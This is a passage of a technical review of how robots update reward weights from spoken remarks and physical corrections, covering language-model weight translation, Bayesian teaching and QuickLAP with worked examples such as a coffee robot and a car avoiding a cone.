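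In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write the robot's program and save each correction as a readable rule or piece of code. Six people taught the robot to stand a cup on a table and then to stand a box on a shelf. With the notes from the cup, they gave 0.83 corrections per trial on the box, down from 4.67. When nobody could correct the robot during the second task, it succeeded with the notes from four of the six people and never succeeded without notes. The two failures came from people who had given only one correction on the cup. People don't comment on a grasp that happens to succeed, so the robot has no note to use if that grasp later fails.

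A saved note such as "keep the cup away from the laptop" is easy to check and delete. But it doesn't include how strong the preference is, so the language model has to estimate how big a detour is justified, and its estimate may vary each time.

### The same number, kept or deleted

With k = 10, the temporary cost makes the coffee robot choose exactly as it would with a learned weight of w_d = 10, but the robot deletes the temporary cost at the end of the trip and keeps the learned weight.

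| | Temporary cost term | Retrained policy | Saved note | Lasting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scene | The person has to repeat the correction | Works if the scene looks similar | Works if the robot finds the note and applies it sensibly | Works wherever the robot can measure the feature |
| What the user can check | The costs on a map, during the task | The commands the robot gives itself | The text | One number per feature |
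| Data | Training examples once, then one sentence | Hundreds of demonstrations, then hundreds of corrections | One or more corrections and a strong language model | A suitable feature list and a few remarks |
| After a misread sentence | One bad trip | A bad habit until the next retraining | Bad trips until someone deletes the note | Bad trips until later remarks outweigh it |

The last row is the strongest argument for temporary changes. If the learner that considers w_d = 5 and w_d = 10 equally probable mistakes "farther" for "closer", as ExTraCT did with the pineapple, it puts 73% on w_d = 5. The next remark, understood correctly, only brings it back to even odds, where the two routes tie, so the person has to complain a third time before the robot goes round. With a temporary cost, the mistake would have affected only the first trip.

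A correction that fixes a robot's behaviour in one scene can leave the underlying error in place. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, people corrected a robot across a series of scenes, and a correction that worked immediately could still leave a mismatch that appeared only when the surroundings changed. People who have to find each mismatch by watching the robot will get tired of doing so.

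### When the weights should stay as they are

Many corrections have nothing to do with what a person values. "Move a bit to the left" usually means that the gripper is about to miss. Chen and colleagues describe a gripper that misjudged depth and let go of an object too high above a surface. Someone watching can see immediately that the release is too high. A learner that treated "lower" as evidence about weights would conclude that this person likes things low and apply that preference to the coffee. The robot should fix the movement and, if anything, save a note about its camera.

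For safety, the problem with a weight is that other terms can always outweigh it. At w_d = 10 and w_t = 1, the robot accepts up to four extra seconds to stay 0.4 m farther from the keyboard. If a chair in the way makes the long route take 10 s instead of 8, that route scores −5 and the short one −4, so the robot carries the cup past the keyboard even if the person meant that it never should. Raising the weight only increases the delay the robot will accept. The constraints that Sharma and colleagues add can fail in the same way, because they are also penalties that other terms can outweigh. A rule such as "no closer than 30 cm" allows no such trade-off, and the robot can obey it at once without estimating anything.

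It also helps to set some limits that spoken corrections can't change. Bucker and colleagues move each point of the path from its old position towards the new one, but stop it at the edge of the region the planner allows. A misread remark can still produce a poor path, but only inside that region.

The drawback of rules is that too many can leave a robot with no allowed route. A robot told to stay 30 cm from the laptop, the window and the person at the desk may be unable to reach the desk. A weighted sum always gives the robot a best route, even if people dislike it, whereas a robot with rules has to stop and ask which one to relax when they conflict.

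The designer must also decide when a rule expires. A rule about avoiding a laptop should last beyond the current task. Keeping it when the person meant it only for today adds three seconds to each trip, while dropping it when they meant it permanently may lead to coffee spilling on the keyboard. So it makes sense to keep a rule about a hazard by default and let the person remove it. Cui and colleagues used a button for this because their system could not interpret "undo that". The button removes only the latest correction, so a household robot with dozens of standing rules would have to show people the list.

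## Can a language model translate a remark straight into weights?

With a saved note such as "keep the cup away from the laptop", a language model has to judge on every trip how long a detour is justified. A designer can instead ask the model to give that judgement as a number. The prompt describes each feature and includes the current weights and the person's remark. The model outputs new weights, which an ordinary planner uses to choose the next route. This method needs no training data, and nobody has to write a likelihood or work out whether the remark is a description or a correction.

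### Three remarks to the coffee robot

Suppose the prompt explains that the robot weighs distance from the laptop against trip time, with a weight from 0 to 10 for each, and that the current weights are w_d = 5 and w_t = 1. The replies in this table are illustrative and don't come from a real model:

| Remark | Weights returned (w_d, w_t) | Ratio | Next trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5, 1 | 5 | Route A, past the laptop |
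| "Stay farther from the laptop" | 8, 1 | 8 | Route B, the long way round |
| "That took ages" | 8, 2 | 4 | Route A |
| "I said away from the laptop" | 10, 2 | 5 | Route A |

Each reply looks sensible because it moves the weight the person mentioned in the right direction. But after three remarks, two of them about the laptop, the ratio is back at 5 and the coffee still goes past the keyboard.

The first reply worked partly by luck. The routes tie at a ratio of 7.5, so an equally reasonable answer of 7 would have left the robot on route A. The prompt doesn't include the routes, so the model can't work out the ratio at which the robot switches.

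The second reply undid the first. Including the whole conversation in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the new weights will still satisfy the earlier remark. A learner that stored both remarks as inequalities would find that no ratio is both above and below 7.5, and it could then look for a third route or ask the person. The third reply reached the top of the scale for w_d and left w_t unchanged because the person hadn't mentioned time. A reply of "8, 1" looks the same whether the weights are well supported or a guess.

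### "I'm feeling dizzy"

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) applies this method to a simulated car whose planner minimises a weighted sum of penalties. GPT-4o-mini receives a description of each penalty, some rules of thumb, a description of the traffic, the current weights, the passenger's remark and the conversation so far. It first writes down what the passenger seems to want. It then returns all six weights as whole numbers from 0 to 10, along with a target speed, and describes the change in everyday language. The car uses the new weights only after the passenger confirms that description.

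These are some of the numbers it returned. The second and fifth remarks followed the ones above them in the same conversation:

| Remark | Speed | Acceleration | Steering rate | Steering angle | Lane position | Collision risk | Target speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally." | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
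| "I am running super late, be super fast." | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| "I am running late." | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| "We are very late, please be quick." | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

Older methods couldn't have linked the remark in the first row, "I'm feeling dizzy," to specific features, because it names none. A sentiment scorer would have detected only that the passenger was unhappy with the whole trip. The language model raised the penalties on sharp acceleration and steering, which make passengers dizzy.

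The sizes of the changes are less convincing. "Super late, be super fast" and "running late" produced the same numbers except for a one-point difference on collision risk, which neither remark mentioned. The software divides each number by the average of the six and multiplies the result by a hand-tuned value, so six equal numbers would reproduce the hand-tuned weights. "Drive normally" instead put the weight on speed 31% above the hand-tuned setting and the other five 6% below.

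The driving tests don't show whether passengers would like the results. The researchers wrote the remarks themselves, and the surrounding traffic kept the car's average speed between 3.1 and 3.5 m/s whatever the passenger had asked for. In another test, the model set the weights from a description saying the car had merged and was at no immediate risk of collision. When the researchers used those weights from the start of the merge, the car hit another vehicle.

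*InstructMPC* (2025) instead uses the language model to turn instructions into predictions for the controller to plan around. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026) notes that research has mostly covered commands and preset styles such as "sporty", with little work on vaguer, implicit preferences.

### Targets are easier to guess than weights

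In Yu, Gileadi and colleagues' *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), GPT-4 mostly sets targets instead of weights. The reward is

R = −Σ wᵢ × nᵢ(rᵢ)

where each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from a target, such as its current height minus the height it should reach, and nᵢ turns that gap into a penalty. The designers chose the weights wᵢ in advance so that all the terms had about the same size. GPT-4 fills in the targets and can switch a term off.

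A language model can probably guess a target more easily than a weight because a target has units. Half a metre from the laptop is the same distance in any room, and the model's training text contains many distances in metres. The meaning of a weight of 8 depends on the other weights and the available routes. However, a target doesn't show how many extra seconds the person would accept to reach it.

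In this system, GPT-4 first describes the movement by filling in a template, then writes code that sets the reward. On 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand, the system solved 90%, against 50% for another system that wrote code to combine ready-made skills. Without the first step, GPT-4 often wrote code that rewarded opening a drawer but not bringing the hand to the handle. These tasks had fixed tests of success, such as turning a tap by 90 degrees, so the 90% doesn't measure how well the system captures preferences.

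People could also correct the robot over several turns. To get a moonwalk, a user first had the robot stand on its back legs, then told it not to worry about the height of its front paws, and then asked for the moonwalk. The result was wrong, so in a fourth instruction the user defined the moonwalk as walking backwards while the feet swing as if the robot were going forwards, and gave a speed of 0.5 m/s.

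When people don't supply a number, the prompt tells GPT-4 to use its best judgement, so the output can't show that the right number is unknown. Earlier preferences can also be lost. In another example, the user had the hand open a drawer and then put an apple inside "while keep it open". The code for the second request cleared every earlier reward term before adding its own, and it kept the drawer open because the user had mentioned it again. If the coffee robot worked this way, a person might have to repeat the remark about the laptop with every new request.

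### How close do the weights come to an expert's?

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) compared weights from a language model with weights chosen by human experts. Its simulated robot searches a house for an object while balancing five aims: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. The researchers trained the robot once on random mixtures of weights, so it can adopt new ones without further training. ChatGPT received one instruction and returned the five weights. The researchers measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions.

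| Source of the weights | Similarity to experts' weights | Share of comparisons won with human judges |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction, ChatGPT reasoning step by step | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| 50 choices between two runs | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 25 choices between two pairs of runs | 0.935 | 0.650 |

The other ways of prompting ChatGPT produced similarities between 0.48 and 0.53, so its proportions may have been little better than equal weights. Each test scenario prioritised one or two aims. Because no weight can be negative here, a program that ignored the instruction and weighted all five aims equally would still score 0.45 against an expert who cared about only one aim, and 0.63 against an expert who split the weight evenly between two.

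Yet the robot's behaviour came second when people judged which run suited a scenario, and the method needed one sentence instead of 25 comparisons. A planner can behave acceptably with rough weights if they fall on the right side of the switching points. But the winning share would be 0.5 by chance, so none of the methods did very well.

### Several answers instead of one

A single reply gives no measure of confidence, but a designer can get one by asking the same question several times. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the answers vary. Suppose the model gives 6, 8, 8, 9 and 12 for w_d, with w_t fixed at 1. Four of the five answers would send the robot along route B.

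Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, turn such a set of answers into a probability for any weights w:

P(w | words) ∝ exp(−β_l × average distance from w to the sampled answers)

For the learner that considers only w_d = 5 and w_d = 10, the average distances are 3.6 and 2.2. With β_l = 1, the learner assigns 80% probability to w_d = 10. If the person then picks route B over route A, the exponential choice rule raises that probability to 92%.

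The 80% depends heavily on β_l, which the designer chooses. With β_l at 0.5 it would be 67%, and at 2 it would be 94%. The spread of the answers also measures how much the model's guesses vary, not how much doubt the remark leaves. A model that habitually answers "8" would look certain even when the remark was ambiguous.

Mahmud and colleagues also tried asking the language model for a range for each weight, but sampling worked better. They tested the method with simulated users on two tasks, choosing driving routes on real maps and moving around a small simulated home. The method needed fewer comparisons than a learner that used only comparisons. In the home task, after five pieces of feedback, it predicted users' preferences with 92% accuracy using the small model Mistral-7B, against 82% for comparisons alone.

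The choice of model mattered a great deal. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was about the same as with comparisons alone, but the user's loss from the robot's behaviour was nearly three times as large because the model returned badly wrong weights for some instructions. Adding language feedback can therefore give worse results than using comparisons alone if the model translates it badly.

The proportions of the weights barely improved with more comparisons, so the words seem to have set them almost at once. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that the comparisons mainly adjusted the overall size of the weights, which doesn't change the best route.

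The other way to get probabilities is to have the model score each candidate weight. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) ask a model to rate a user's preference for price on a scale from 1 to 5. They take the probability it gives to each digit as the next word and rescale the five probabilities to add up to one. These probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, so the researchers ask those models to write them out instead. With Gemma 2, an open model from Google, flight recommendations were right 48% of the time using the scored digits and 41% using the written probabilities.

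This method gives a separate distribution for each feature, so it loses the correlations between them. The sentiment learner uses such correlations to raise its estimate of A after the remark "B is bad".

### Five rounds of flights

Qiu and colleagues tested whether language models revise their beliefs about a person as evidence builds up. They simulated 624 users with fixed weights on a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the user preferred. Because the model learned from choices rather than remarks, the test leaves out the difficulty of interpreting words. They compared the models with an exact Bayesian learner that started with all 624 users equally probable.

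| Learner | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 45% | 58% |
| People, on 48 of the users | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2, trained on the right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, trained on the exact learner's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Exact Bayesian learner | 58% | 81% |

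Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Most of the untrained models hardly improved after the first round, and 30 rounds didn't help Gemma either. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the models as often falling back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Gemma also did worse for users whose preferences were further from its initial expectations. A model that sets the weights of features nobody mentioned probably relies on similar expectations.

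In what Qiu and colleagues call Bayesian teaching, small models were trained to imitate the exact learner's recommendations, including its early mistakes. This also raised two other small models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) from 38% to 75% and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) from 37% to 68%. Both did worse when trained on the right answers instead. A likely reason is that the right answer in the first round depends on preferences the model could not yet have observed, whereas the exact learner's guess follows from the evidence so far. The skill also carried over to hotels and, less strongly, to real products in a simulated web shop.

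Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the same trained models in October 2026. The Gemma model trained to imitate the exact learner made the same recommendation as that learner 84% of the time, against 69% for the one trained on right answers. When the imitating model disagreed, it tended to favour the exact learner's second choice. The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from its middle layers. But the models put more probability on their chosen flight than the exact learner did, so even a model that has learned to update well can be overconfident.

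All of these models are small or several generations old, so their low scores may not apply to current models. Qiu and colleagues left open whether their training would help larger models, or models that reason in words before answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues reused the three small models, so they didn't test this. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* studies a stronger model, but it compares the model's general probabilistic reasoning with that of humans and doesn't test learning about a user.

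### Who should do the arithmetic?

The best argument for direct translation is that it can handle a wide range of remarks, whereas an exact learner would need a probability for every possible remark. Direct translation also uses what the model has learned about people. When 500 real people chose flights, the untrained models did well from the start, probably because most people want similar things, but the models didn't improve with experience.

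The models trained by Bayesian teaching even beat the exact learner on real people. This is weaker evidence against Bayes' rule than it seems, because Qiu and colleagues' exact learner rules out any weights that don't fit a choice, whereas the exponential choice rule allows for careless choices.

Qiu and colleagues also found that dividing the work helps. When they had untrained models state the user's preferences and left the choice of flight to a separate program, accuracy rose from 42% to 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma picked the right flight only 38% of the time even when given the exact learner's conclusions about the user. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gain from a different division, in which the language model supplies the relevant factors and a Bayesian network computes the probabilities. Its estimates were 30% better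 than those the models gave directly.

The gain from explicit inference may shrink as models improve. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma did slightly better choosing flights itself (76%) than when the separate program chose from Gemma's stated beliefs (72%). Explicit inference would still let a person inspect the probabilities, remove a misheard remark and recompute the rest. But someone has to write down the features and the possible weights, which Qiu and colleagues consider too hard for tasks like web shopping.

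For the coffee robot, with a few measurable features and preferences that should last for months, it makes sense to let the language model interpret the words and to keep the running estimate of the weights outside it. MAPLE and QuickLAP both do this, QuickLAP with two language-model calls. The designer then has to avoid counting a remark twice. If the model sees the whole conversation each time, and the learner multiplies each new answer into a posterior that already includes the earlier remarks, one request for the long way round counts again after every later remark. Mahmud and colleagues' formula avoids this by computing the probability of the weights from all the remarks together and using it only once.

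## How can a physical correction settle what the words meant?

QuickLAP learns from physical corrections as well as from language. Suppose a partly self-driving car drives too close to a traffic cone. The driver shouts "stay away!" and turns the wheel. The tone is clear, but the words don't name an object. The turn gives a precise path, but that path also takes the car into a puddle. On its own, the turn could mean that the driver dislikes cones, likes puddles or wanted the other lane.

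### From a push to a change in the weights

The mathematics of the push came first. Bajcsy and colleagues studied people who pushed a robot arm while it carried a cup. When someone pushes, the robot bends its planned trajectory, τ_R, around the point of contact and keeps the two ends where they were. It treats the bent version, τ_H, as the trajectory the person wants. The feature difference between the two is ΔΦ = Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ_R), and the likelihood of the correction is

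P(τ_H | τ_R, w) ≈ exp(w·ΔΦ − λ‖τ_H − τ_R‖²)

The first term is the improvement as the person sees it. The second, weighted by λ, reflects people's reluctance to push hard. An exact version would divide by a sum over every trajectory the person might have wanted, which takes too long to compute while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate that sum using trajectories close to the planned one, which leaves the planned trajectory's reward to subtract.

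The prior is a bell curve centred on the current weights, with variance α. After taking logarithms, the learner looks for the weights that maximise

w·ΔΦ − ‖w − w_old‖² / 2α

The effort term has gone because it doesn't depend on w. The slope is zero where ΔΦ = (w − w_old)/α, so

w_new = w_old + αΔΦ

This is the coactive learning rule again, but the robot applies it during the run and replans the rest of the trip.

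Suppose the car's two features are distance from the cone and distance from the puddle, both scaled so that a higher value is safer. The driver's turn raises the first by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.4. With α = 1, the cone weight rises by 0.5, as it should, and the puddle weight falls by 0.4. If the puddle weight was 0.3, it is now −0.1, and the car will steer towards puddles.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. The arm started with the wrong weights, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table or passed it over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the trajectory to aim for. One version of the robot learned from pushes, and the other gave way to them and then returned to its old path. In all three tasks, people pushed with less force and for less time when the robot learned, and the cup's path came closer to the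 intended one. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the other 1.7. They found neither robot easier to predict.

Each of these tasks had only one weight to learn, so the robot could not credit a push to the wrong feature. Bajcsy and colleagues point out that a robot with more features would have to work out which ones a push was meant to correct.

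### Updating one feature at a time

Real users' corrections don't isolate a single fault, according to a 2018 abstract by Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI reproduces in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). Their simple remedy, which they first published that year and describe again in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), is to update only the feature that the push changed most.

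They first simulated a person who wanted the coffee carried closer to the table but tended to accidentally pull the robot's arm towards their own body. A robot that updated every weight wrongly learned that the person wanted the cup near them, and the person had to undo this. The person corrected this robot at 5.24 time steps on average, against 3.56 for the robot that updated one weight at a time. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two robots behaved identically.

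Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm. When both the cup's height and its angle were wrong, the one-feature rule learned more accurate weights than the ordinary rule. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle's weight but learned the height's weight less accurately than the ordinary rule did. In both tasks the one-feature rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo, although they didn't push for less time or with less force.

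The rule gets this case right because the cone's feature changed by 0.5 and the puddle's by only 0.4. But if the puddle had been a little closer and its feature had dropped by 0.6, the car would have wrongly inferred that the driver likes puddles and learned nothing about cones. The size of the puddle feature's change depends partly on where the puddle is, which has nothing to do with what the driver meant.

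People can also isolate a feature by moving the object instead of the robot. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the robot replay the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. The robot's speed, posture and path length stay the same, so only the moved object can explain the edit. In a simulated scene with a cup beside a laptop, all of their models learned from corrections to the arm to assign a high cost to the area around both objects, although only the laptop was to be avoided. When the researchers moved the laptop away instead, one of the models learned a cost close to the true one. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves, so the study doesn't show how other people would use this method. Language also works when the person can't move the object, as when a driver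 in the middle of a turn refers to a traffic cone.

### Adding the words

Abi Nader and colleagues add the utterance u to Bayes' rule as a third factor:

P(w | τ_H, τ_R, u) ∝ P(τ_H | τ_R, w) × P(u | τ_H, τ_R, w) × P(w)

The first factor is the correction likelihood from above. QuickLAP replaces the second with estimates from a language model, which was GPT-4o in the experiments. Both calls to the model include the remark and the feature differences ΔΦ.

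The first call returns a feature mask, r, with a 1 for each feature the remark is about and a 0 for the rest. The mask controls the prior. For each feature, the prior is a bell curve centred on the current weight, with precision (one divided by the variance)

Λ = 1 / [α(r + ε)]

where ε is a tiny number. With α = 1, a feature on the mask has Λ of about 1 and its weight can move freely. A feature off the mask has a very large Λ, which holds its weight almost still. Abi Nader and colleagues set ε to one millionth, so Λ is about a million. The example below uses 100, so that the leftover movement is large enough to see.

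The second call returns two numbers for each feature. The shift, μ, is how much the remark suggests the weight should change. The confidence, m, lies between 0 and 1 and sets the variance of the shift:

σ² = k² (1 − m)² / (m + ε′)²

Here ε′ is another tiny number, and k sets the overall scale. QuickLAP then treats μ as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants. With k = 1, σ² is about 0.1 at a confidence of 0.76, 1 at 0.5, and about 10 at 0.24.

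Let δ be the change in one weight. The logarithm of the posterior, apart from constants, is

δΔΦ − ½Λδ² − (μ − δ)² / 2σ²

The three terms come from the push, the prior and the words. Setting the slope to zero gives

ΔΦ − Λδ + (μ − δ)/σ² = 0

and multiplying by σ² and solving for δ gives the update for each feature:

δ = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

When the language model is very confident, σ² is close to zero and the change is μ. When it has almost no confidence, σ² is huge and the change is ΔΦ/Λ, as in the push-only rule. In between, the change is a weighted average of the two. For a feature on the mask, the words get a weight of 1/(1 + σ²), so at a confidence of 0.76 they get ten times as much weight as the push.

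Because this is an average, a push and a remark that both call for an increase of 0.5 raise the weight by 0.5, not 1. QuickLAP also resets Λ with every correction instead of letting it grow as evidence accumulates. The tenth "stay away from the cones" can therefore move the weight as far as the first, so the car adapts quickly if the driver's preferences change, but its estimate of them never becomes more certain.

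### The cone and the puddle

The driver's turn has ΔΦ = +0.5 for the cone and −0.4 for the puddle. The values of μ, σ² and Λ below are illustrative:

| Feedback | Feature | μ | σ² | Λ | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push alone | Cone | – | – | 1 | +0.5 |
| | Puddle | – | – | 1 | −0.4 |
| Push and "stay away from the cones" | Cone | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.95 |
| | Puddle | 0 | 10 | 100 | −0.004 |
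| Push and "stay away!", both on the mask | Cone | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | +0.48 |
| | Puddle | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | −0.34 |

For the specific remark, the cone's change is (0.1 × 0.5 + 1) / (1 × 0.1 + 1) = 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95, and the puddle's is (10 × −0.4 + 0) / (100 × 10 + 1), or about −0.004. So the car learns nearly all of what the driver meant about cones and picks up almost no error about puddles.

With the vague remark, the language model includes both objects in the mask and proposes a small increase for each, with low confidence. The result is close to what the push alone produces, so the car still learns to put less weight on puddles.

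But the driver shouted "stay away!" while pushing away from the cone and towards the puddle, so the shout can hardly be about the puddle. A language model that uses ΔΦ this way would leave the puddle off the mask. The weights would then change by +0.48 and −0.004, even though the driver never said "cone". The update formula can't make this inference because it handles each feature separately, so the inference has to happen in the first call.

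The two signals can also conflict. In a user study, one driver told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. If that mistake changes the cone feature by −0.5, the push alone lowers the weight by 0.5. If the driver also says "stay away from the cones", the weight rises by 0.86, using the same values as in the table. With the vague version it falls by 0.43, so words can outweigh a mistaken push only if the language model is confident about them.

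### Simulated drivers and arms

Abi Nader and colleagues measured error as the average squared difference between the learned and true weights, after rescaling both sets so that only their proportions mattered. They compared QuickLAP with the push-only rule and with two reduced versions of QuickLAP. The masked version uses the words only to choose which weights the push may change. The language-only version drops ΔΦ from the update formula but still includes it in the language model's prompt.

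In the first simulation, a robot arm carried an object to a goal with a block in the way. Avoiding the block meant moving away from the goal, so a push could look like a lack of interest in getting there. Averaged over six remarks, the errors were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Push only | 0.102 |
| Masked push | 0.100 |
| Language only | 0.043 |
| QuickLAP | 0.044 |

The mask alone hardly helped, so nearly all of the gain came from the proposed shift μ. Some of that gain may reflect larger steps, since QuickLAP lets μ reach five times the size of ΔΦ, while the other two learners base their steps on ΔΦ alone. A masked learner that took larger steps would have been a useful comparison.

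The driving simulation had four scenes and up to six features. The simulated driver cared most about cones and other cars, and corrected the car four times per run:

| Scene | Push only | Masked push | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, one cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

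Abi Nader and colleagues summarise the improvement as an error reduction of over 70%. Compared with the push-only learner, error fell by that much in the two simplest scenes, but by only 23% and 35% in the other two. One likely reason is that the remarks were meant to be about cones, while the largest true weight in the crowded scenes was on distance to other cars. A prior that keeps unmentioned weights fixed also preserves any errors in them.

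The six remarks ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". Across the scenes, QuickLAP's error was 0.277 with the vaguest remark and 0.167 with the most specific, compared with about 0.514 for the push alone. The masked learner had the same error, 0.369, for every remark except "Be careful", so the language model apparently chose much the same features for "Watch out for that thing" as for "Steer clear of the cone". This is good evidence that it can use the push and the scene to work out what "that thing" is.

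### "Move to the right lane"

In the driving simulation, too, the language-only version did about as well as the full method, with an error of 0.202 compared with 0.206 in the four-lane scene. The two versions also performed similarly in a pilot study with 12 expert users, who steered a simulated robot arm with a 3D mouse and explained their corrections aloud. Both versions beat the push-only rule.

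Abi Nader and colleagues then ran a study with 15 non-experts, who each drove in three scenes with a different learner in each. The researchers showed them the driving behaviour to teach. Participants then corrected the car by steering wheel, pedals and voice, and watched what it had learned. This time QuickLAP's error was significantly lower than that of both the language-only version (p = 0.015) and the push-only version (p = 0.040). Participants also ranked it above both. They rated it more understandable and more collaborative than the push-only version, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

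The difference came from how people talked. The simulated drivers talked about the object to avoid, but the non-experts often gave instructions about actions, such as "move to the right lane". The car has no feature for being in the right lane. Its nearest feature measures how well it stays centred in whatever lane it is in. The instruction also omits the driver's reason for wanting the right lane, which is probably the cone.

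The formula shows why the push matters when the words are unclear. Without ΔΦ, the change is μ/(Λσ² + 1). For "stay away from the cones", that is 1/1.1, or 0.91, close to the 0.95 with the push. For a remark the language model can't interpret, such as one with μ = 0.1 and σ² = 10, the change is 0.01 without the push and 0.46 with it. In the simulations, the language model could nearly always tell which feature a remark was about, so dropping the push did little harm.

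This safeguard works only if the mask includes the cone. If the language model's mask for "move to the right lane" covers only lane position, the cone's weight stays fixed no matter how clear the push was.

The physical context also helped with speech errors. One participant pronounced "cone" as "coin", and the language model identified the right word because the scene contained a cone and no coins.

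These were again assigned preferences, not people's own. The method is also slow for a car. Recording the remark takes about a second, transcribing it takes one or two more, and the two calls take up to 1.5 seconds each, so the weights change roughly three to six seconds after the driver starts to speak. At 10 m/s, the car travels 28 to 60 m in that time. Abi Nader and colleagues expect smaller models running in parallel to cut the delay to less than a second.

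### Does the push count twice?

The push enters the formula as ΔΦ and also appears in the prompt that produces μ. Using it to interpret the words is legitimate because the second factor in Bayes' rule is the probability of the remark given the push. The meaning of "that thing" may therefore depend on which way the car moved. The push counts twice only if μ also includes evidence from the push rather than the words.

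Suppose the driver turns the wheel and says only "ahh!" The sound contains almost no information about cones, so the shift μ should be near zero with very low confidence, and the cone's weight should rise by about 0.5. But the prompt shows a jump in distance from the cone, so the language model might reasonably return a shift of 1 with a confidence of 0.76. The weight then rises by 0.95, and nearly all of the extra increase comes from counting the same physical correction twice.

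Something like this probably happened in the experiments. The six remarks in the robot-arm simulation included "AHH!" and "Go left." The language-only version still averaged less than half the error of the push-only version across the six, so the information about which feature mattered must have come partly from the prompt.

The prompt for the second call adds another complication because it describes the current weights as those "after a Physical Intervention Update". Suppose the cone's weight was 5 before the push and 5.5 after it. The language model receives 5.5 and returns a shift of 1, which would bring the weight to 6.5. If the program applies the formula to 5.5, the weight ends at 6.45 and the push is counted twice. If it applies the formula to the weight before the push, as the published algorithm does, the weight ends at 5.95, well short of 6.5.

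The damage is limited because the result always lies between the shift from the words and the shift from the push, so repeated evidence can't move a weight beyond the larger of the two. QuickLAP also keeps only its best estimate of the weights between corrections, so the repetition doesn't add confidence in later rounds. The larger problem is that the words are no longer an independent check on the push. If the driver swerves by accident and the language model treats the swerve as a sign of what the driver wants, μ will reflect the same mistake instead of correcting it.

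The limit on μ ties the two signals together even more closely, because QuickLAP caps every shift at five times ΔΦ. If the driver steers away from the cone and adds "and slow down" but hasn't yet braked, ΔΦ for speed may be zero, and then the shift for speed is also zero, whatever the language model outputs. For the same reason, QuickLAP can't learn from a remark made without a physical correction. Abi Nader and colleagues leave that case to future work.

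A designer could measure the overlap by sending the same prompt with a meaningless sound in place of the remark. Any resulting shift would come from the push, and the program could subtract it. Hiding the push from the language model entirely would be worse, because the model does much worse with remarks like "Careful!" when it has no information about the push.

The method also depends on the confidence scores being well calibrated. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that they are, but describe calibration as an open problem. Small differences in confidence matter, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.76 raises the words' share of the update from half to about 91%.

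### Comparing a demonstration with the shortest path

*Masked IRL*, by Hwang and colleagues, uses whole demonstrations instead of pushes and clarifies the remark in a separate step before learning. For example, someone might guide the arm with the mug along a route and say "stay away".

The language model (GPT-5 for this step) receives the remark, the demonstrated route and the shortest path between the same two points, and has to work out what the person was referring to from how the two routes differ. Suppose the remark is "stay away" and the demonstration passes 0.5 m from the laptop and 0.6 m from the person. If the shortest path passes 0.1 m from the laptop and 0.6 m from the person, "stay away" must mean the laptop. If the shortest path also passes 0.5 m from the laptop, the demonstration shows nothing about the laptop, even though the demonstrated route is the same. The shortest path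 serves the same purpose as the robot's planned trajectory in QuickLAP.

The prompt tells the model to keep the person's wording and complete it, for example as "Stay away from the laptop". When several readings fit, the model returns them all, and each becomes a training example. It returned 1.12 readings per remark on average.

A second model, GPT-4o, then marks which of the 19 inputs to the robot's neural network reward matter for the completed remark. The inputs are the gripper's position and rotation, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. For "Stay away from the laptop", the correct mask keeps only the gripper and laptop positions.

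### Teaching a reward to ignore what doesn't matter

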